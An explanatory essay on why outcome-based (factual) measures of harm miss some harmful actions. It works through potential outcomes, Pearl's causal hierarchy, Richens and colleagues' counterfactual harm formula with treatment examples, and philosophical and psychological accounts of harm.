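# Why measures of harm based only on observed outcomes miss some harmful actions

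## Harm, outcomes and what would have happened otherwise

Doctors, courts and drug regulators need to decide whether an action did harm, and how much. The obvious method is to count the deaths, injuries or losses that followed, but these outcomes don't always settle the question. For example, a patient with a serious disease takes a drug and dies a week later. The hospital's record contains the diagnosis, the dose and the date of death, but these don't show whether the patient would have lived without the drug. A doctor or a grieving family will care a good deal whether the drug killed someone who would have lived or merely failed to save someone who would have died anyway.

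A proper trial with thousands of patients would resolve much of the uncertainty left by a single case, but not all of it. Two treatments can produce exactly the same results in a perfect trial even though one kills people who would have lived without it and the other kills nobody.

### Two outcomes for each person, only one of them observed

Statisticians who study cause and effect suppose that each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. Once the doctor acts, one of these becomes what Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, call the factual outcome. The other is counterfactual, meaning that it would have followed from the action the doctor didn't take. Comparing the two requires a number for how good each outcome is for the patient, which economists and philosophers call its utility. In the simplest case, survival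 has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The comparison also requires a default action, which is the alternative that the doctor's action is compared with. Here the default is giving no treatment.

For a group of patients, the distribution of outcomes if everyone took the treatment is a marginal distribution, and so is the distribution if no one did. The joint distribution is more detailed. It gives the share of patients who would survive either way, the share who would die either way, the share whom the treatment saves and the share whom it kills. In an example from Wu and Wang with two groups, labeled A and B in the table, 40% of patients in each group would survive without treatment and 60% would survive with it.

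| | Would survive without treatment | Would die without treatment | All patients, if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with treatment** | A: 40%, B: 10% | A: 20%, B: 50% | 60% |
| **Would die with treatment** | A: 0%, B: 30% | A: 40%, B: 10% | 40% |
| **All patients, if untreated** | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The totals at the edges are the marginal distributions, which are the same for both groups. The four inner cells are the joint distribution. In group A, the treatment saves 20% of patients and kills none. In group B, it saves 50% and kills 30%. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome with treatment minus the mean outcome without it. It is 20 percentage points in both groups, since 20 minus 0 and 50 minus 30 both equal 20.

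A randomised trial assigns patients to treatment or no treatment by chance, so the treated patients give an estimate of the right-hand column and the untreated patients give an estimate of the bottom row. Nobody can observe the inner cells, because the same patient can't both take the treatment and go without it. A larger trial makes the estimates of the right-hand column and bottom row more precise. Those values limit what the inner cells can be, but in this example the limits are loose enough to allow both groups.

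Suppose the patient who died took part in such a trial. If they came from group A, the treatment did not kill them, because it kills nobody there. If they came from group B, the chance that they would have lived without it is 30 in 40, or three in four. This difference can matter in court. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes the rule in civil cases that a defendant is to blame for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's action. A claim over the death would pass that test in group B and fail it in group A, even though the two trial reports would be identical.

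### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns associations, such as a shop learning from its sales data that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Doing concerns the effect of an intervention, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Old sales figures are not enough to predict this effect, since customers may react differently from the way they did when the price last rose, but an experiment can measure it. Imagining concerns how something that has already happened would have gone otherwise, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took.

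Someone who can answer the questions about imagining can also answer the others, but the reverse is not true. Observation alone does not settle what an intervention would do, and an experiment alone does not settle what would have happened to its subjects under a different treatment. Pearl explains that experimenters cannot go back and withhold the drug from subjects who have already taken it. The scheme is still in common use, for instance in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). Wu and Wang translate it into potential outcomes. On their reading, questions about doing need only the marginal distributions of those outcomes, while questions about imagining need the joint distribution or one particular person's unobserved outcome.

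An experiment alone can't establish what would have happened otherwise, so researchers usually add a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, describing how its causes produce it. Some causes are background factors that the equations don't explain, such as a patient's DNA, and the model assigns a probability to each value they can take. Once the background factors have their values, the equations determine everything else, including what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

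*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates all three levels with a small model of a clinic that has two drugs, here called P and Q. The background factor is the patient's age, and patients are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors prescribe P to the oldest fifth, those at 0.8 or above, and Q to everyone else. Patients on P recover if their age is below 0.4. The cut-off for Q is lower by an adjustable amount, set here to 0.1, so patients on Q recover if their age is below 0.3.

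A randomised trial ("doing") would show that P is the better drug, since 40% of patients would recover if everyone took P and 30% if everyone took Q. Someone who only reads the clinic's files ("seeing") will wrongly conclude that Q is better, because 37.5% of the patients on Q recover while nobody on P does, as everyone on P is too old for it to work.

Suppose a patient took Q and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered on P. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the background factors from what happened. She received Q, so her age is below 0.8, and she did not recover, so it is at least 0.3. The second, action, is to replace the doctors' prescribing rule with "drug P". The third, prediction, is to run the recovery equation again. On P, she recovers if her age is below 0.4. One fifth of the range from 0.3 to 0.8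 lies below 0.4, so the probability that she would have recovered is 20%. If her file gives her age as 0.35, she would certainly have recovered.

The 20% depends on the model's equations and could not be derived from the trial results alone. A rival model in which no patient recovers on both drugs would yield the same trial results, 40% on P and 30% on Q. But in that model, giving everyone Q instead of P would deprive 40% of patients of a recovery they would otherwise have had, compared with 10% in the original model. A structural causal model therefore gives an answer only by assuming how the treatment works. Wu and Wang acknowledge that this can be demanding, since it requires having the right model and being able to infer the background factors from the evidence.

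### What "factual" covers

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines a factual measure as an average of scores that each depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred. Death rates, expected utility, financial cost and the rewards that standard machine-learning systems maximise are all factual in this sense. The average treatment effect is also factual, because it is the difference between two such averages. In Pearl's terms, factual measures include everything that belongs to seeing (observation) and doing (intervention).

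Factual measures would still miss some harmful actions even if groups A and B both had ideal control groups, however large. People who evaluate social programmes often call a control group "the counterfactual", but it is made up of other people, so it can only be used to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients on average without the treatment. That average does not show which of the treated patients would have done better without the treatment, or how many.

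Dividing patients into finer categories can still miss harm to some of them. Wu and Wang describe ten people who have the same recorded characteristics and gain 0.1 on average from a treatment. A common rule in personalised medicine is to treat whenever the average effect for patients of that type is above zero, so all ten would get the treatment. But five of them might gain 1 each while the other five lose 0.8 each, for the same average of 0.1. Better records would separate the two groups only if someone knew what distinguished them and measured it.

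The average effect of treatment on the treated, which compares how patients who received a treatment fared with how those same patients would have fared without it, is a borderline case. It sounds counterfactual, and one can write it in Pearl's notation as a question about imagining. But Wu and Wang classify it under doing because it needs only the two marginal distributions among treated patients, and Richens and colleagues likewise count it among the factual statistics. This seems right. In groups A and B, with random assignment, it is the same 20 points as before.

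### Worse off than otherwise

Philosophers usually state what the factual measures leave out with the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the account is mistaken but calls it probably the most widely held. The account concerns overall harm, so if you break my leg while saving my life, you have harmed me in one respect but probably benefited me on balance.

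The modern account owes much to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who came to it from criminal law. John Stuart Mill had held that preventing harm to others is the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition, and Feinberg saw that he could not assess this principle until he had decided what "harm" meant in it. He published an analysis in *Harm to Others* in 1984, then tried to improve it in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986) and test it on hard cases, especially those where the careless act came before the victim's birth. One of his notes shows that comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can help measure how serious a harm is, as well as whether there was one. In this case, a small boy falls from a cliff towards certain death on the rocks, touches an uninsulated electric wire on the way down, and dies at once. Feinberg concludes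 that the electric company's negligence harmed the boy, but that it left him worse off than he would otherwise have been for perhaps one second, which greatly reduces the gravity of the harm.

Some later philosophers have attacked the account, often with cases in which a second threat would otherwise have done similar damage. Others have defended it, including Justin Klocksiem in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). The phrase "without the action" also leaves open what the agent would have done instead. Feinberg wondered in another note whether the comparison should be with what the agent ought to have done. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) makes the choice explicit by treating harm as always harm by one thing rather than another. Suppose a woman lives happily in one country but would have been happier in a second. Living where she does harms her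 relative to life in the second country, but not relative to life somewhere worse. Northcott argues that once the comparison is fixed, whether something harms her is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened.

Richens and colleagues use a default action for the same purpose. They imagine a patient who dies after going without treatment. If a passing bystander with no duty of care left the patient alone, the natural default is no treatment, which is what the bystander did, so the harm is zero. If a doctor withheld a treatment that clinical guidelines required, the natural default is the treatment, and the expected harm is above zero. They say that the default is only a baseline and does not imply moral approval. The best available drug may still do harm compared with no treatment. They do not offer a general method for choosing the default, and compare the choice to picking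 the baseline treatment in a trial. This is reasonable, but it means that whoever chooses the default makes some of the moral judgement before calculating the harm.

Richens and colleagues added a statistical measure of harm to the philosophy. Given a structural causal model, a utility and a default action, it averages how much better off each person would have been under the default, counting zero for anyone who would not have been better off. With no treatment as the default, harm is 0 for group A and 0.3 for group B. They define benefit the same way, but using how much worse off each person would have been under the default, which gives 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility, so the average treatment effect is correct as a net figure. A person choosing a treatment may not need more than that figure. Wu and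 Wang caution that knowing the joint distribution does not necessarily improve a decision that can be stated using the marginal distributions alone.

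## A patient kept from recovering: measures that look only at what happened to one person

Averages can hide harm to some members of a group, but a measure that looks only at one person's outcomes can also miss harm. Suppose Ruth is in hospital with an infection, and her health is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her doctor has prescribed a medicine that would raise it to 90. Someone swaps the medicine for a dummy pill, and a week later her health is still 40.

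A before-and-after measure of harm subtracts how well off someone is after an action from how well off they were before it. For Ruth this is 40 minus 40, so by this measure the swap did no harm. Counterfactual harm, with the real medicine as the default action, is 90 minus 40, or 50.

*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) discusses similar cases from Feinberg. In one, a kidnapper keeps a model from entering a beauty pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before. In another, a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. If we compare only the patient's condition before and after treatment, the doctor has done the patient good.

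Before-and-after measures can also count help as harm. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a drug that slightly slows her rapid decline. She is worse off after taking the drug than before, even though it only helped her.

### Thresholds

Another approach is to ask only whether someone ends up in a bad state. If every level below 50 is bad, Ruth's 40 counts as a harm of 10. But she was already at 40 before anyone swapped her pills, so the 10 doesn't measure the effect of the swap.

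Thresholds also miss losses among people who are doing well. Richens and colleagues mention a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. Say she had $20,000 in savings, won $1 million and has $520,000 after the theft. She is far richer than before the draw and above any plausible threshold for a bad state, but the thief has cost her $500,000. A before-and-after measure detects this loss if "before" means the moment before the theft. It misses the loss if the thief intercepts half the payment on its way to her bank, because then her balance only goes up.

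Thresholds do reflect something people care about. Hanser (2008), in *The metaphysics of harm*, imagines having to impose a moderate loss of well-being either on someone very well off or on someone whom it would leave badly off. He thinks we should spare the second person, even if the two losses are the same size. Northcott replies that on a proper measure of well-being the two losses are not the same size. That seems a fair answer, and it means the case doesn't require a threshold.

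One could also let the threshold vary. Richens and colleagues discuss a proposal by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern in which an outcome can count as harm only if it falls below a "default utility" chosen for the case. For the lottery winner, this could be the utility of the full prize. The theft then counts as harm, but only because whoever set the threshold knew what she should have had. The proposal also uses counterfactuals to test whether the action caused the bad outcome.

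### Two patients with the same chart

Paul is in the next bed with the same infection, also at 40. Someone swaps his medicine too, and a week later he is still at 40. Nobody has tested Paul's infection for resistance to the drug, but it is resistant, so the real medicine would not have helped him.

| | Before | After | With the real medicine | Before-and-after loss | Shortfall below 50 | Counterfactual harm |
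|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 40 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| **Paul** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both charts show health at 40, then a swap of medicine, then health at 40 again. Any rule that uses only the chart must give Ruth and Paul the same number. If the number is 0, the rule misses the harm to Ruth, and if it is 50, the rule counts a harm to Paul that didn't happen. Any number *h* in between is too low by 50 − *h* for Ruth and too high by *h* for Paul, so the two errors always add up to 50, whatever formula the rule uses. The same argument works for whole populations.

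Counting every swap of a patient's medicine as a harm of 50, on the grounds that swaps are the sort of act that does harm, gives the right answer for Ruth but reports a harm to Paul that did not happen. Richens and colleagues consider a similar rule for risky treatments, under which a death after a riskier treatment would count as worse than the same death after a safer one. Whoever swapped Paul's pills behaved just as badly and deserves the same punishment, but the swap did not make him any sicker. Perry separates harm from fault in the opposite kind of case, arguing that someone who damages another person's interests has harmed them even if nobody was at fault.

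If the hospital had tested both infections for resistance, the records would differ, and a rule could assign a harm of 50 to a swap when the infection is treatable and 0 when it is resistant. But to write that rule, someone would first have to work out what the medicine would do for each kind of patient.

None of this makes harm easier to discover. A hospital with only the two charts can't tell which patient the swap harmed. If it knows that half of such infections respond to the drug, its best estimate of the counterfactual harm is 25 for each patient. The argument is about the quantity being estimated. For Ruth, that quantity is 50 because her infection would have responded to the drug, though her chart doesn't show this.

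### How defenders of before-and-after measures reply

Unruh discusses a case very like Ruth's, in which a patient is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that delays the recovery. One of Unruh's replies is that the patient is still worse off than she was before she fell ill. But the same is true of Paul, so this can't show what the swap did to Ruth. Unruh also points out that a longer illness is a more severe harm, and that the doctor has made this one longer. But "longer" means longer than it would otherwise have been, which is a counterfactual comparison. Unruh credits the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson with another suggestion, that the drug leaves the patient with worse prospects of recovery. This is also counterfactual, because prospects concern what would happen, which Ruth's chart doesn't include.

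Unruh's main reply is more successful. She distinguishes suffering harm, which is a state, from harming, which is an action, and offers the before-and-after comparison only as an account of suffering harm. Ruth and Paul are then in the same harmed state and should get the same number. Unruh grants that if the doctor also harms the patient and the comparison can't explain why, then the comparison is a worse account of harming than of suffering harm. Her reply is consistent, but it leaves open whether the doctor harmed Ruth.

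Unruh does not think the before-and-after comparison is enough even for suffering harm, because someone born with a painful condition has never been better off. A threshold for being badly off isn't enough by itself either, because a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points has suffered harm but is still very intelligent. Unruh therefore combines the two, so that a person suffers harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it was before. Seana Shiffrin, whom Unruh quotes, is less troubled by cases like the professor's, and objects that comparative accounts would count a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars as a harm.

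Perry keeps the before-and-after comparison for harming as well, but he thinks courts should often set compensation by what would have happened without the wrong. He also allows that "compensation" may be the right word when someone had a duty to improve a person's position and failed, even if that person is no worse off than before. So a judge could find that the swap did not harm Ruth and still award her damages for the lost 50 points. The disagreement is then partly about the word "harm", since the court has to work out what the medicine would have done whichever definition it uses.

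*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024), a more recent defence, holds that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about what caused what rather than on a particular theory of causation. That may help when a loss has more than one possible cause, but Ruth is no worse off than she was, so the swap can't have caused her to become worse off.

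### Hanser: losing a good, or not getting it

Hanser rejected before-and-after comparisons in 2008 because of cases like Ruth's. If someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness, your sight stays as it was, yet they have harmed you. But he also rejected the counterfactual comparison. One of his examples, which Northcott quotes, is the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who shatters his legs in an accident and then gets bionic ones that make him faster than ever. The accident left him better off in the long run, but Hanser says it was a harm at first. Another example is death. Hanser thinks a dead person has no level of well-being, not even zero, so there is nothing to compare with the life they would have had. Northcott disagrees and would give death a value of zero.

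Hanser instead treats harm as an event. In his definition, quoted by Richens and colleagues, someone suffers a level-1 harm when they lose some quantity of a basic good, such as sight, and receives a level-1 benefit when they gain some. They suffer a level-2 harm when something prevents them from receiving a level-1 benefit, and so on for higher levels.

If health is a basic good, this gives the right answers for both patients. Ruth suffers a level-2 harm because the swap prevented her from gaining 50 points. Paul suffers none because he would not have improved on the real medicine either. But their charts are the same, so the difference must come from the word "prevented". The swap prevented Ruth's recovery because she would have recovered on the real medicine.

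A defender could answer that prevention is a kind of causation, and that a cause doesn't always change the result. If a second saboteur was waiting to swap Ruth's pills, the first still prevented her recovery, even though she would have stayed ill without him. This is a real problem for the plain counterfactual comparison. But we would call it prevention only if the medicine would have worked had nobody interfered, and that is still a counterfactual.

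Richens and colleagues object instead that Hanser's definition cannot attribute a harm to a particular action. It does not distinguish a patient who dies because of the doctor from one who dies because of the disease, since both lose the same goods. Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, leaves that distinction to a separate account of harming. On his approach, we first define what it is to suffer harm and then specify how an agent must be related to that harm to count as having done it.

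Hanser's own example shows that the second step needs a comparison. A doctor operates on a shortsighted patient and improves his vision from 20/250 to 20/200, which is still poor. The patient would not have had 20/200 vision without the operation, so in one sense the doctor brought about this bad state. But the doctor didn't harm him, because his sight would otherwise have been worse. Hanser concedes that if we remove comparisons from the account of suffering harm, they "reemerge" in the account of harming.

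He then proposes a sufficient condition for harm. An agent harms someone if acting in one way rather than another helps explain why that person is in a bad state rather than a better one. He defines "helps explain" as a chain of counterfactuals of the form "if one thing had been different, the next would have been too."

Hanser's condition is a chain, so an action can meet it even if the victim would not have been better off without that action. Suppose we bury radioactive waste in a region that will later have earthquakes, and three centuries from now a leak kills thousands of people. Our energy policy also affected who met whom and when they had children, so under a safer policy these people would never have existed, and they would not have been better off. But they died young because there was waste in the ground, and the waste was there because of our choice. Each link is a counterfactual,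 and together they connect us to the deaths. Hanser therefore still relies on counterfactuals, but he reaches a different verdict from the usual counterfactual account.

Another objection to the event view, from Northcott, is that temporary and permanent blindness seem equally harmful if the harm is the event of being blinded. Hanser has suggested that a period of blindness could count as one long event, but Northcott thinks this abandons the original idea that the harm was the blinding. Lee, in *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming*, argues that an event counts as suffering a harm only because it causes a harmed state, which would make Hanser's account a version of the state-based account he set out to replace.

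### Harman: causing a bad state

In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) starts from another case in which the victim would not otherwise have existed. A woman has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now blind. If she waited three months, she could have a different child who could see. She doesn't wait, and her blind child has a life worth living. Her decision doesn't make him worse off, but Harman thinks that she harmed him.

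On Harman's account, you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. These states are bad in themselves, not because the person would otherwise have been better off. The account doesn't cover the robbed lottery winner, but because Harman offers only a sufficient condition for harm, it doesn't imply that the thief did her no harm.

Richens and colleagues object that "causes" contains a hidden counterfactual, since formal methods for deciding what caused what rely on counterfactuals. But Harman states the counterfactual openly, saying that an action causes an event if the event would not have occurred without the action, though she adds that there are other ways to be a cause. By this test, the swap caused Ruth's continuing illness, because she would have been well without the swap, but not Paul's, because he would have been ill anyway.

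Perry replies to the general charge that causal accounts of harm are really counterfactual accounts. He argues that what it means for one event to cause another is a separate question from what makes the second event harmful, so harm need not be counterfactual even if causation is. This is a good point about definitions, and Harman's blind child shows that it matters. Harman needs to claim only that the child would not have been blind if his mother had waited, not that he would have been better off. But Perry's reply does not help a measure based on the charts, because whatever causation is, the charts alone don't show that the swap caused Ruth's illness to continue but not Paul's.

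The shortsighted patient is also a problem for Harman, who discusses a similar operation. She answers that the doctor caused the patient's particular level of bad sight but not his disability, which he already had. On that reasoning the doctor does no harm, but neither does a man in a bar who worsens someone's already poor sight by hitting him with a broken bottle. Harman therefore adds another sufficient condition for harm and suggests two ways to word it. One is that you harm someone if you worsen a bad condition they were already in, which sounds like a before-and-after comparison. The other is that you harm someone if you cause them to be in a bad state "rather than in a better state", which compares their state with an alternative.

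Harman keeps the original condition, so the mother still harms her blind child. But Harman also thinks that deafening a child who can hear is worse than conceiving a child who will be deaf. Both actions cause deafness, and the first also deprives a child of a life in which he could hear.

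## Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Doctors can choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and half of the other 40% recover by themselves, so 80% survive. With treatment 2, the 80% of patients who aren't allergic to it survive. A perfect trial would therefore show the same survival rate and the same average treatment effect, 30 percentage points, for both treatments.

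To find out who would have survived without treatment, Richens and colleagues write a structural causal model with three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. On treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are resistant and not robust. On treatment 2, all allergic patients die, including robust ones, and everyone else survives.

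| Treatment 1 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | All patients, if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with treatment 1** | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| **Would die with treatment 1** | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| **All patients, if untreated** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

| Treatment 2 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | All patients, if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with treatment 2** | 40% | 40% | 80% |
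| **Would die with treatment 2** | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **All patients, if untreated** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When the default action is no treatment, harm is the share of patients who would survive only without the treatment, and benefit is the share who would survive only with it. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4.

The survival rates and the fact that treatment 1 never kills anyone determine every number in the first table. The second table also depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among robust patients and everyone else. If the allergy occurred only in patients whom the disease was going to kill, treatment 2 would have the same table as treatment 1, and a harm of 0. If it occurred only in robust patients, the harm would be 0.2. The survival rates are the same in all of these cases. A later section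 works out what range of harm trial data allow in general.

### The formula, term by term

Richens and colleagues first define the harm of an action once its outcome is known:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the action, *x* is the circumstances (such as the patient's medical history), and *y* is the outcome that occurred. The default action is *ā*, and *y′* is an outcome that the default might have produced. The sum runs over every possible *y′*.

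The term P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to *y′*, given what actually happened. Calculating it takes the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The difference between the two utilities is how much better off the patient would have been under the default. The formula takes the maximum of this difference and zero, so that patients who would have been worse off under the default don't cancel out other patients' losses. The utility depends on the action as well as the outcome, so it can include the unpleasantness of the treatment. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

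A patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but this doesn't reveal whether they were robust, so there is still a 50% chance that they would have lived untreated. The harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. For a patient who survived treatment 2, the harm is 0, because no outcome is better than survival. The harm is also 0 for a patient who died after treatment 1, because they can't have been robust.

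A doctor can average these figures over the possible outcomes before treating anyone. For treatment 2, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, as shown in the table.

Richens and colleagues mention an assumption, which they call standard in clinical trials, that a patient who died after treatment would have had the same chance of surviving without it as the average untreated patient. Under this assumption, both treatments have a harm of 0.5 for each death and 0.1 overall. This is correct for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, which kills nobody.

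### Why average utility can't separate the treatments

The theorem that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility has a short proof. Let *u* be a patient's utility with the treatment and *v* their utility without it. Their benefit is max{0, *u* − *v*} and their harm is max{0, *v* − *u*}. At least one of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is always *u* − *v*. The average of *u* − *v* over all patients is the average of *u* minus the average of *v*. Each average depends on only one marginal distribution, so the difference doesn't depend on the joint distribution.

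For treatment 1, the theorem gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and for treatment 2 it gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both equal the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8.

So if two treatments have the same expected utility, any extra harm from one must be matched by an equal extra benefit. Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 kills an additional 10% of all patients, who would otherwise have lived, and saves an additional 10%, who would otherwise have died. Someone who cares only about expected utility would be indifferent between these two treatments and a third that killed 20% and saved 50%.

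Richens and colleagues separate the two treatments with a harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is how strongly the decision-maker dislikes causing harm. The expected value is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 is better whenever λ is positive. The treatments tie if λ is zero, and treatment 2 is better only if λ is negative, which would mean the decision-maker prefers to cause harm.

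| Weight λ | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

When both treatments are available, the size of the weight doesn't matter. This is the easiest case for a harm penalty, because the survival rates are tied and the penalty causes no extra deaths. But if the hospital runs out of treatment 1, the size of the weight can decide whether patients are treated. A doctor with weight λ accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. The benefit of treatment 2 is four times its harm, so a doctor with any weight above 3 would leave patients untreated, and half of them would die instead of a fifth. Richens and colleagues think that medicine calls for a relatively large weight, and in an example about drug doses they use 10 and 100, either of which would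 lead a doctor to withhold treatment 2.

The result also depends on the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that some patients who die on treatment 1 would have survived on treatment 2. In the model, these are 16% of all patients, because 20% die on treatment 1 and four fifths of those aren't allergic to treatment 2. If treatment 2 is the hospital's standard care and we make it the default, treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16 and treatment 2 has a harm of 0. Treatment 2 is then the better choice if we give harm any positive weight.

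Richens and colleagues reply that people normally measure the harms of a medicine against a placebo or no treatment. If a drug works less well than another for some patients, we call it less beneficial for them, and harmful only if they would have been better off untreated. That is a fair account of how doctors talk, but it doesn't show that "no treatment" is the right default once a doctor has decided to treat and is choosing between two drugs.

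### Counting the deaths that the drug caused

A hospital could try to avoid counterfactuals by recording why each patient died. It would then find that 20% of patients on treatment 1 died of the disease, while 20% of patients on treatment 2 died of an allergic reaction to the drug. A rule that penalises deaths caused by the drug correctly favours treatment 1, and it is factual because it uses only recorded outcomes.

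But this rule gives treatment 2 a score of 0.2, twice its counterfactual harm, because half of the patients killed by the drug would have died of the disease without it.

We can see what each number is good for by supposing that someone invents a test for the allergy. If the hospital leaves the allergic patients untreated, drug deaths fall from 20% to zero, but survival rises only from 80% to 90%, because half of the patients spared the drug die anyway. This gain of 10 points is the counterfactual harm of treatment 2. (If the hospital gives the allergic patients treatment 1 instead, survival rises by 16 points, which is the harm of treatment 2 with treatment 1 as the default.)

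The two measures differ more if the allergy occurs only in patients who were going to die of the disease. Treatment 2 still causes drug deaths in 20% of patients, but its counterfactual harm is 0. A doctor who penalised drug deaths would prefer a drug with a slightly lower survival rate and no allergic reactions, and so would let some patients die to avoid killing others who would have died untreated. In the original example, the counterfactual harm of 0.1 seems the better number for choosing a treatment.

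The count of 0.2 is still useful, because a manufacturer needs to know how often its drug sets off a fatal reaction, and a doctor who kills a dying patient has still killed someone. The drug may also kill within an hour when the disease would have taken a month, but the comparison can account for this by putting a value on the lost month. Counterfactual harm can be as small or as large as the time lost, which was perhaps one second for Feinberg's boy who touched the electric wire.

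Records of the cause of death also miss harm from drugs that leave no separate trace. If a drug killed patients by lowering their resistance to the disease, their death certificates would list the disease as the cause. To blame the drug, a pathologist would have to work out that the patients would have recovered without it.

Someone who already knew that half of the allergic patients were robust could calculate the harm correctly by counting each death after treatment 2 as half a harm. This would rank the treatments exactly as harm-penalised utility does. But if a new strain of the disease killed 90% of untreated patients, the correct fraction would fall from a half to a tenth. Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed adjustment of this kind works after every such change.

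### Whether people prefer treatment 1

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no study of doctors. Psychologists have, however, asked other people to make similar choices.

*Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) describes an experiment in which subjects considered a vaccine that would greatly reduce the death rate in one group and slightly raise it in another group of the same size. The test for group membership was unavailable, so nobody could know which group they were in. Many subjects would not recommend the vaccine, but these same subjects were more favourable if it affected both groups equally, although the overall improvement was the same. They therefore cared about something that the average death rate does not measure.

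The subjects in the vaccine study may have disliked an unequal distribution of gains as well as the harm. In another study that Baron describes, some subjects said they would vote against a gasoline tax even though they thought it would do more good than harm. Of these, 75% gave harm to some people as a reason, but 85% said the tax was unfair.

Safety products raise the same issue without dividing people into groups. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) report five studies of betrayal aversion, the tendency to accept less protection overall to avoid a tiny risk that the safety product itself will cause harm. In a choice between two cars described by Newsday, the first car carries a 2% risk of death in a crash. The second carries a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag will kill the driver. Most people chose the first car, which is almost twice as dangerous.

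Harm-penalised utility would produce this choice only if the weight on harm were above 99, even assuming that everyone killed by the airbag would otherwise have lived. In a different version, the experimenters attributed the extra 0.01% to other factors that might make the airbag open with more force, and most people chose the second car. The victims seem no more likely to have otherwise survived in one version than in the other. People therefore seem to care about betrayal by a device meant to protect them, as well as counterfactual harm.

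The same aversion appears with vaccines. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a March 2021 experiment in which over a third of 888 US residents were averse to betrayal. This aversion reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%.

### The vaccination experiments

Most of the evidence concerns omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from a failure to act. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe an experiment they published in 1990. Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. The subjects gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their child.

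Anyone trying only to keep the child alive would accept a rate of up to 10. Most subjects gave answers well below 9, and these subjects' average was about 5. At that rate the vaccine saves roughly twice as many children as it kills, so the average answer corresponds to a weight of about 1 on harm. Some subjects would not accept any risk from the vaccine, which no finite weight can explain. Baron adds that subjects gave similar answers when they imagined setting policy for large numbers of children, and that some said they would be more responsible for deaths from the vaccine than for deaths from flu.

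In one variation, the experimenters said that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway, and the subjects' reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply. The number of vaccine deaths had not changed, so the subjects were not judging by that number alone. They may have been less reluctant because the vaccine no longer caused those children counterfactual harm. Baron and Ritov suggest instead that people normally treat deaths from the vaccine and deaths from flu as separate quantities, and give more weight to the increase in one than to the decrease in the other. On that view, the instruction encouraged the subjects to think of a single quantity.

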